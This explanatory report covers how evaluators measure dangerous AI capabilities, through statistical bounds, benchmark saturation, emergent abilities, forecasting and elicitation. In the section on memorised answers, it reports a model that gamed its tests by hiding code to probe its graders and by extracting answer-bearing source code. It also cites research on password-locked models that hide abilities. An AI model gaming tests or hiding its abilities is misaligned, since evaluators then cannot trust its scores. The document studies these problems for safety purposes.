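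The table shows the same shares of gains and losses in tests of three sizes.

| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant change? | Upper bound | Passes a limit of 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | −4.0 to 10.0 | No | 8.9 | No |
| 500 | 1.6 | −0.1 to 6.1 | No | 5.6 | No |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | 4.3 | Yes |

The two rules give opposite answers in every row. The largest test is the only one that finds a significant change, and also the only one that gives enough evidence to allow the update. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer gains from testing more thoroughly. About 875 questions would have been enough for a limit of 5 points.

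The same reasoning applies when a model fails every time. If it attempts a complete cyberattack 30 times and never succeeds, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row in 5% of cases:

$$(1 - 0.095)^{30} \approx 0.05$$

An attacker with a 9.5% chance of success per attempt would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 failed attempts and no successes. That is feasible for a short exercise but perhaps not for one that takes the model a day and costs thousands of dollars.

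These bounds cover only chance, not the elicitation gap.

### When a model solves nearly every task

An evaluator can find an upper bound only if the model fails often enough. Once the model solves nearly every task, the test set is saturated, and the success curve used to estimate its time horizon could fall to 50% at almost any task length beyond the longest tested.

METR (2026) tried to stay ahead of this in January by expanding its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved over 80% of them. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. But Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She didn't take the 12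 hours literally, partly because the human times for many of the longest tasks were estimated rather than measured. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Under a 40-hour limit, a gate based on the best estimate would have easily passed Opus 4.6, while one based on the upper bound would have halted it. Saturation therefore leads to false passes when the rule uses the best estimate and false stops when it uses the upper bound.

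Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, put the upper bound for Opus 4.6 at 60 hours and doubted that adding harder tasks would solve the problem for long. If METR had two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, that would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. The work would also take months, so the tasks may be too easy for the latest models by the time they are ready. Chan thought it likely that by the middle of 2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could be used to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

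He considered several substitutes, including uplift trials, forecasts, surveys of a developer's staff, and outside auditors with access to company information. Trials are slow, forecasters may know too little about the newest models, and outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its employees. Another suggestion in the discussion of his post was to use unsolved problems. If mathematicians release a set of open problems in June, the old and new models can attempt them at the same time, and neither can have seen the answers. This would show whether the new model is better, but a model can be dangerous long before it solves open problems, so failing them would be little reassurance.

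### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on a harder set of tasks that METR built to measure abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work whose results are harder to score. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The doubling time of 3.6 months also comes from this update. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

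The models did worse on tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The difference may come from reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on the tasks that are hard to score. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

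When deciding whether to allow an update, evaluators can take some reassurance about fully automated research from the weak results on judgment, because such research requires choosing good questions as well as writing good code. These results provide little evidence about abilities such as hacking, where success is clear from whether the attack works.

The update also shows why measurement is getting harder. For very long tasks, evaluators increasingly have to estimate how long people would take instead of measuring it. Once models outperform the people they are compared with, human results no longer serve as a target. Tasks that models still fail often need an expert to grade every answer, and experts are slower than programs and may disagree. An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that a program can grade gets precise results, but about abilities that models have largely mastered.

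### Memorised answers and cheating

A model can also score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the internet and then in training data, which is called contamination. The new version usually has more recent training data than the old one, so part of its apparent gain may be memory. In a safety check, this error leads to safe updates being blocked rather than unsafe ones being allowed. Evaluators also learn nothing more from questions a model has memorised, so those questions no longer work as tests. Keeping tasks private helps, and METR runs its private tasks only through providers that keep no copy of the data.

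When a model cheats, the evaluator is left unsure how to count the run. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

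When a model exploits a loophole to bypass a task, counting the run as a success credits the model with solving the task, while counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved it without the loophole. In deciding whether to allow an update, careful evaluators would use the higher score until they had closed the loophole and run the task again. Breaking into a test environment is also a skill that evaluators should record when they measure cybersecurity capability.

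### Why equal steps need not be equal gains

A rule that limits how much ability an update may add needs a scale on which equal steps always mean equal amounts of ability. Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that no such scale exists for AI. A rise of ten degrees is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but a maths score can show who is better without showing by how much. A person who gets six questions right isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four.

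Lewis argues that a model's ability is not proportional to its time horizon, even though hours have a natural zero and equal units. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 was 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks become steadily harder, so steady progress by the models looks like exponential growth in hours. On METR's older task set, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to solving only about 6% more of the tasks.

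A statistical study of the same data supports part of this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI relates to how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of that time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

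A model's estimated horizon can fall even when the model succeeds at more tasks. When Lewis changed the data to count all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. An update that only made a model more reliable on short tasks could therefore look like a loss of ability when deciding whether to allow it.

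Capability indices have a different weakness. The distances between models depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope, and another curve might fit the scores just as well. Lewis thinks a different curve would change the small gaps more than the overall trend, and he worries more about how people choose benchmarks. They design new ones to distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure.

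Lewis's main example is the apparent acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, though it cautioned that these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Lewis points out that benchmark developers also turned to reasoning at about that time, and that newer benchmarks separate models about one and a half times as sharply as those from before 2024. METR's battery similarly joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. The measures may all show an acceleration because they share a distortion, though Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

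A better conversion can fix part of this problem, as Fithian's does for time horizons, and evaluators can check it by how well it predicts results. They can also use units that matter in themselves, such as the hours of work saved in METR's pilot or the price that customers will pay. Lewis agrees that economic measures are the least bad. People built useful thermometers before they had a theory of temperature, so AI researchers may also find better scales by trial and correction. Lewis accepts the comparison but doubts that there is enough time for that process.

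Lewis grants from the start that scores usually put models in the right order, which is the most important reply for a gate. Stretching or compressing a scale changes the size of every step but not the order of the models. This kind of error undermines a limit on the size of a change, but not a threshold fixed at a particular level. For instance, if an index stands at 130, 140 and 160 in three successive years, progress has doubled from 10 points a year to 20. If each point above 140 counted only half as much, the readings would be 130, 140 and 150, and progress would be constant, but the models would be in the same order.

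Anthropic's threshold of a doubled rate of progress is a limit of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the company's speed-up at about twofold relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had written in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

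The interval starts at 1.3 and includes the threshold of a doubling, so a rule that required proof of a doubling would not yet apply, but one that required Anthropic to rule it out would have applied already, even if the best estimate had been somewhat lower. Lewis's argument adds a doubt that the interval doesn't cover, because the estimate relies partly on the Epoch index and assumes that its points are equal. This distortion could hide an acceleration as easily as create the appearance of one, so it is a reason to look for other evidence of acceleration, such as the hours that researchers save, but not to assume that the true figure is lower.

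The limit of 5 points in the earlier example has the same weakness. A 5-point gain may not matter on easy questions, but on the hardest part of an attack it may be enough to turn failure into success. If each update is allowed to gain up to 5 points over the last version, ten updates could gain 50. A safer rule sets a fixed level in terms of the tasks themselves, such as completing a particular simulated attack, and halts any update for which the upper bound on the success rate exceeds that level. Evaluators can then use the comparison with the old model to see where ability is growing, but they decide whether the update may pass by how far the new model remains below the fixed level.

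## Abilities that appear suddenly between tests

A safety margin below a fixed capability level protects against steady growth, but a sudden jump between tests can exceed it. If a model fails a task every time in one test and completes it reliably in the next, the developer may have had a dangerous model for weeks without knowing it. How likely this is depends partly on how models gain abilities and partly on how evaluators score them, and researchers have argued about it since 2022.

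### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

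One of their examples shows the risk of explaining a failure too quickly. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance without the design change they had suggested.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most such jumps come from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. When they rescored GPT-3's four-digit additions by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth rise. With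 more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers.

Wei and his co-authors had considered this explanation. They found that small models assigned steadily more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they called all-or-nothing scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because the quality of intermediate steps also rises suddenly.

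### A task of 20 steps

Schaeffer's argument is easiest to see in a task that succeeds only if every step does. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing the task is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

The table applies this to 20 steps. The last column gives the number of attempts an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Attempts needed to see a success |
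|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | about 3,750 |
| 80% | 1.2% | about 260 |
| 90% | 12% | 24 |
| 95% | 36% | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 2 |

An evaluator who runs 20 attempts will probably see no successes at 70% or 80%, and may conclude that the model isn't improving. Between 90% and 99%, the evaluator sees the model go from succeeding occasionally to succeeding routinely.

This is partly reassuring, because something measurable was rising all along. But the harm may depend on completing the whole task. A criminal who completes 19 of the 20 steps of a network intrusion may gain nothing, and in that case the danger follows the middle column, which jumps. A smoother score gives evaluators earlier warning, but it doesn't make the danger grow more slowly.

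A small update can also cause much of the rise in task completion at once. Suppose a new harness lets a model notice when a step has failed and retry it once. If the second try is independent of the first, accuracy per step goes from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing the task goes from 12% to 82%, with no change to the weights.

The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. If a model is 99% accurate on 19 steps and always fails the last, its average accuracy is 94%, for which the formula predicts a 29% chance of success, but the true chance is zero. If an update then raises accuracy on the last step to 99%, the chance becomes 82%. Evaluators should report accuracy for each step separately, since an average can hide the one step where the model's failure still prevents the harm.

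### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Some jumps remain when researchers change the score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that accuracy on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when they measured the probability of the right answer, which can rise by any amount. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On additions longer than those in the training data, the models' scores fell into two clusters, even when the score was continuous. Near such a transition, whether a training run produces the ability can depend on chance, and a developer who trains one large model sees only one of the possible outcomes.

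A model can also be too small to have an ability at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual type of language model, cannot solve below a certain number of layers. The problem is artificial, so the result shows that real jumps are possible but not how common they are.

Reinforcement learning may be the more pressing case, because so much recent progress comes from it. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models from two families produced almost no complete solutions for a long time, then improved abruptly. This happened on program-writing puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls. Scoring may again explain part of the jump, because a solution counted only if it was complete. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account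 for tasks of increasing length. A model masters the shorter tasks first. If tasks of the next length are much harder, the model's reward on them stays near zero for a long time, then rises rapidly until it masters them.

A developer who tests a checkpoint during such a plateau could easily conclude that the model will never learn the task. The theorem is a reason to track tasks of many lengths, because a model that has mastered the length just below the dangerous one may be close to a jump, even if it still scores zero on the dangerous length.

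### Partial credit and repeated attempts

Giving partial credit is the easiest way to get earlier warning. Evaluators can start the model at step 12 of a simulated attack, with the first 11 steps already done, to test a late step that it would almost never reach by itself. They can also base the safety margin on the error rate per step. If the threshold is a 36% chance of completing 20 steps, stopping updates at 12% leaves room for the error rate to halve once, from 10% to 5%.

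Forecasting success on a whole task from accuracy on its steps takes a lot of data, though. If a model succeeds on 90 of 100 steps, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 84% to 96%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps of a task could be from 3% to 44%. With 900 successes in 1,000 steps, that range narrows to 8% to 18%.

An evaluator can also measure the whole task directly by having the model attempt it many times. Detecting a success rate of 0.1% with 95% probability takes about 3,000 attempts. On the 20-step task, that rate corresponds to an accuracy of 71% per step. With 59 attempts, the evaluator could reliably detect a success rate of 5%, which the model reaches at 86% per step. The extra attempts therefore give warning much earlier, but they are practical only for short tasks that a program can grade.

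Smoother scores don't always make a test predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 10%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 40%. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability but gets the question wrong. On a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability closely followed training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the other options, the share fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, did not restore the close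 relationship with compute.

### Fine-tuning to bring an ability forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, wanted to predict when a model still at chance would begin to succeed. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear earlier still. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a three-billion-weight model on different amounts of data, $D$, and estimated the pretraining loss $E$ at which scores began to rise for each amount. They then fitted the curve

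$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of the loss at which a model will have the ability without fine-tuning.

The predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point on all four tests tried, when checked against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. That is a fairly wide margin, because on the scaling curve of Meta's Llama 2 models, 0.15 nats separates a model with 70 billion weights from one with about 325 billion.

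How early the method could predict a rise depended on the task. For MMLU, it could do so using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the rise. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 2.3 for a test of grammar, and 1.9 for a test of common sense. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 4.3 would give about eight months of warning and a factor of 1.9 about three and a half. Eight months would allow several rounds of tests, but three and a half months could pass between two of Anthropic's six-monthly reports.

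Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody could check this, because Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, since fine-tuning on one task may not improve the combination. Many of the most dangerous abilities require combining skills in this way.

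### Forecasting scores from loss, computing power or dates

Du and colleagues give the best case for forecasting from loss. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights and tested them on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved smoothly from the start, so a developer could have predicted later scores by extending the curve. On the other four, scores stayed near the level of guessing until loss fell below 2.2, so extending the curve would not have predicted the rise. The models shared data, design and way of splitting text, so the figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other developers' models.

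*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend. Small changes to the set-up could change which pattern appeared. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and then fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

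The strongest evidence that forecasting can work comes from GPT-4. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts that OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's score on the programming test HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The average score improved smoothly, though progress on individual problems was sometimes irregular. OpenAI could forecast this far ahead because small models already solved some of the problems. Snell and his co-authors, who worked with models still at chance, could forecast across only about a fourfold increase in compute.

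*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by hiding the newer results of 38 models and predicting them from the older ones. The best method used release dates to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict results on particular benchmarks. Its typical error for leading models was 8.2 percentage points. The error was 9.5 points for a similar method based on Elo ratings, which come from people comparing two models' answers, and 11.9 points for predicting directly from training compute. The benchmarks were ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate longer forecasts for agents would be.

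The researchers then used the Elo method to forecast agents' results for January 2026. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 55% with a simple harness and 66% with the best public ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted 54% and 87%. Better harnesses moved the predicted date for reaching 90% on the software test from January 2028 to March 2026, so a forecast can be almost two years late because earlier models were poorly tested.

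The forecasts also had wide error ranges. The best guess for when models would reach 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The best guess for when they would match experts at AI research engineering was also December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Forecasts this uncertain can help a developer decide which tests to build first, but the errors are too large for deciding whether one update may pass.

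### Warning signs inside the network

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for warnings within a single training run. Howe trained 30 small transformers differing only in random seed and tracked when they learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying what had followed it before. This ability requires a component that carries information from the previous token. That component formed a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the training run, and its timing predicted almost perfectly which models would learn to copy first. The best possible rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

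Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on 20 new runs in two set-ups that had not been used to fit it. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them. To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn to copy. The rule raised none at first, but when Howe designed an artificial language in which the same component was useful for another purpose, it raised a false alarm in all 10 models that could not learn to copy. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's output eliminated all 10 false alarms. The 975-step gap was not constant either. It more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments in training.

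Few studies of early warning test for false alarms this carefully. The results are encouraging for abilities whose inner workings researchers understand. But nobody has identified a comparable component for planning a network intrusion or guiding a novice through laboratory work, so this method can't yet protect against the jumps that matter most.

### Faster progress across releases

An ability can also appear sooner than expected because overall progress has sped up. This differs from emergence, which concerns one ability in one model or family of models. A capability index can rise steadily while many separate abilities jump, and it can accelerate without any of them jumping.

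Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. Extending the old trend from GPT-4 Turbo's 127 points in April 2024 gives a best score of about 141 in November 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

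In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted on. For three of four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the future rate of progress remains uncertain. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks that models attempted only five times and without tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. There was also little data on this measure from before reasoning models.

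If progress accelerates, a developer can test more often. More frequent tests help less when an ability appears suddenly, because a model may score zero on an all-or-nothing test until just before that point. To detect such an ability earlier, the developer needs scores that give partial credit, more attempts at each task, or fine-tuning that draws the ability out early.

### Predicting which ability comes next

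When OpenAI published its models' losses alongside their capabilities, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). The remark is a little unfair to outsiders, who could hardly make predictions on a scale based on OpenAI's private code. But Pachocki, who had the figures, says he doesn't know which abilities will appear at the next levels either.

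The GPT-4 forecast and the work of Snell and his co-authors are the best replies to Yudkowsky, since both predicted a particular result at a particular scale. In each case, though, someone had already chosen the ability and written a test for it. A developer can use such methods to estimate when a model will pass an existing hacking test, and can test earlier if the date is close. But these methods can't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for, so a forecast that every known danger is far away is not a good reason to approve a much stronger model with less testing.

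## Drawing out the model's full ability before scoring it

A dangerous model can appear safe even on a well-chosen test if evaluators don't draw out its full ability. Elicitation is the process of drawing out that ability through better prompts, tools, computing time or training, and evaluators can spend anything from an afternoon to several months on it.

### Why a score is a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the evaluator's prompt. It possesses the capability if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, in a test of translating French words into English, an evaluator can ask the model to act as a professional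 translator but can't paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

An evaluator can prove that a model has an ability with one good prompt, but can't prove that it lacks the ability without ruling out every untried prompt. Leaving aside luck, cheating and memorised answers, a test can therefore underrate a model's ability but not overrate it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, concludes that a claim about a model's ability is a claim about a test set-up unless it states how the evaluators drew the ability out.

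Greenblatt's definition leaves out abilities that fine-tuning would easily add. The definition is reasonable for a model that customers can only prompt, but too narrow for one whose weights are public or stolen, since anyone who has the weights can train it further.

### What each method costs

Evaluators usually start with better prompts, such as ones that ask the model to plan or split up the task. They can then let the model make several attempts and pick the best, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, build a harness in which it revises its own work, and allow more computing time per task. Fine-tuning on the task itself comes last. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers.

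*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such methods on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ scores as well with the method as a model trained with compute $C'$ scores without it, the method's compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
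|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on a language benchmark | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| An agent harness for programming | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |

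Most of the gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Anthropic's policy at the time required new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, so on some benchmarks, changing the prompt could raise a model's score more than the extra training that triggered a test. Davidson and his co-authors took their figures from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single one. The gains are also often narrow. Learning to use a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic, while more training helps with almost everything.

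A more recent estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much compute when running the model to reach the same score.

The more powerful methods also require deeper access to the model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads answers, which is enough for all of the methods except fine-tuning. Black-box access can include a version of the model without safety training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. White-box access also gives the evaluator the model's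 activations and gradients, and lets them choose the training objective.

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access and little time. The EU Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build a harness for the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access may suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results. Black-box access seems insufficient for deciding whether a model may be updated, because that decision always depends on the results and an update that looks minor can add a lot of ability.

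### Several attempts and better harnesses

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and allowed each model unlimited answers. Counting a task as solved if any answer was right raised scores by 6 to 17 points, with the smallest gain on the FrontierMath mathematics problems and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On that exam, further attempts added 25 points if the model was told after each one whether it was right, and 9 points if it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but less realistic for laboratory work, where a novice may not find out which step went wrong.

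The same amount of computing can also be used for one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting it into ten attempts raised the share of exam questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that an attacker could improve a hacking agent more by repeatedly refining the prompt than by repeated sampling, even on a small computing budget.

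Switching to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard from 42% to 78%, but a different harness doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such gain for the same model. When METR resampled its results many times, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex, OpenAI's harness, than in METR's in only 14.5% of the samples. This may be partly because the commercial harnesses assume a user who checks in on the work. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR's harnesses may also have been good enough to leave little room for improvement.

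### More computing time per task

In recent tests, the largest gaps between measured and full ability come from limits on computing time. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, and until late 2025 a higher cap rarely changed the result, because models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that newer models keep making progress for much longer. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solvable only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A run at the higher cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attacker could make 100 attempts for about $1,000.

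A token cap mostly cuts off the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. The Last Ones is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

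A low token cap therefore shortens the measured time horizon. AISI uses a stricter version of this measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the cap was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. With the lower cap, AISI had measured a doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate the difference equals about 13 months of progress. If the limit on the time horizon were 8 hours, the same model would pass when tested with the lower cap and fail with the higher one.

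Other abilities respond much less. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
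| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. METR saw little effect when it gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens on METR's own tasks. Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, and where the usual budget is small for the task. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so these scores are lower bounds on the models' ability.

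### Improving a harness and benefiting from one

A model can also rewrite its own harness, or another model's. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to improve a harness from the ability to benefit from an improved one. In its set-up, one model attempts a batch of tasks. A second model reads the records of those attempts and edits the first model's written skills and, on one benchmark, its prompts and memories. The first model then attempts the next batch, with its weights unchanged.

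The choice of editing model made little difference. Across seven models, the average gains from the best and worst editors' changes differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any of three benchmarks. On SkillsBench, a set of varied practical tasks, the smallest editor, with nine billion weights, produced an average gain of 3.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2.3. But the gain depended a great deal on which model used the result, as the scores on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified show.

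| Model solving the tasks | Solved with the original harness | Largest gain from an improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 points |

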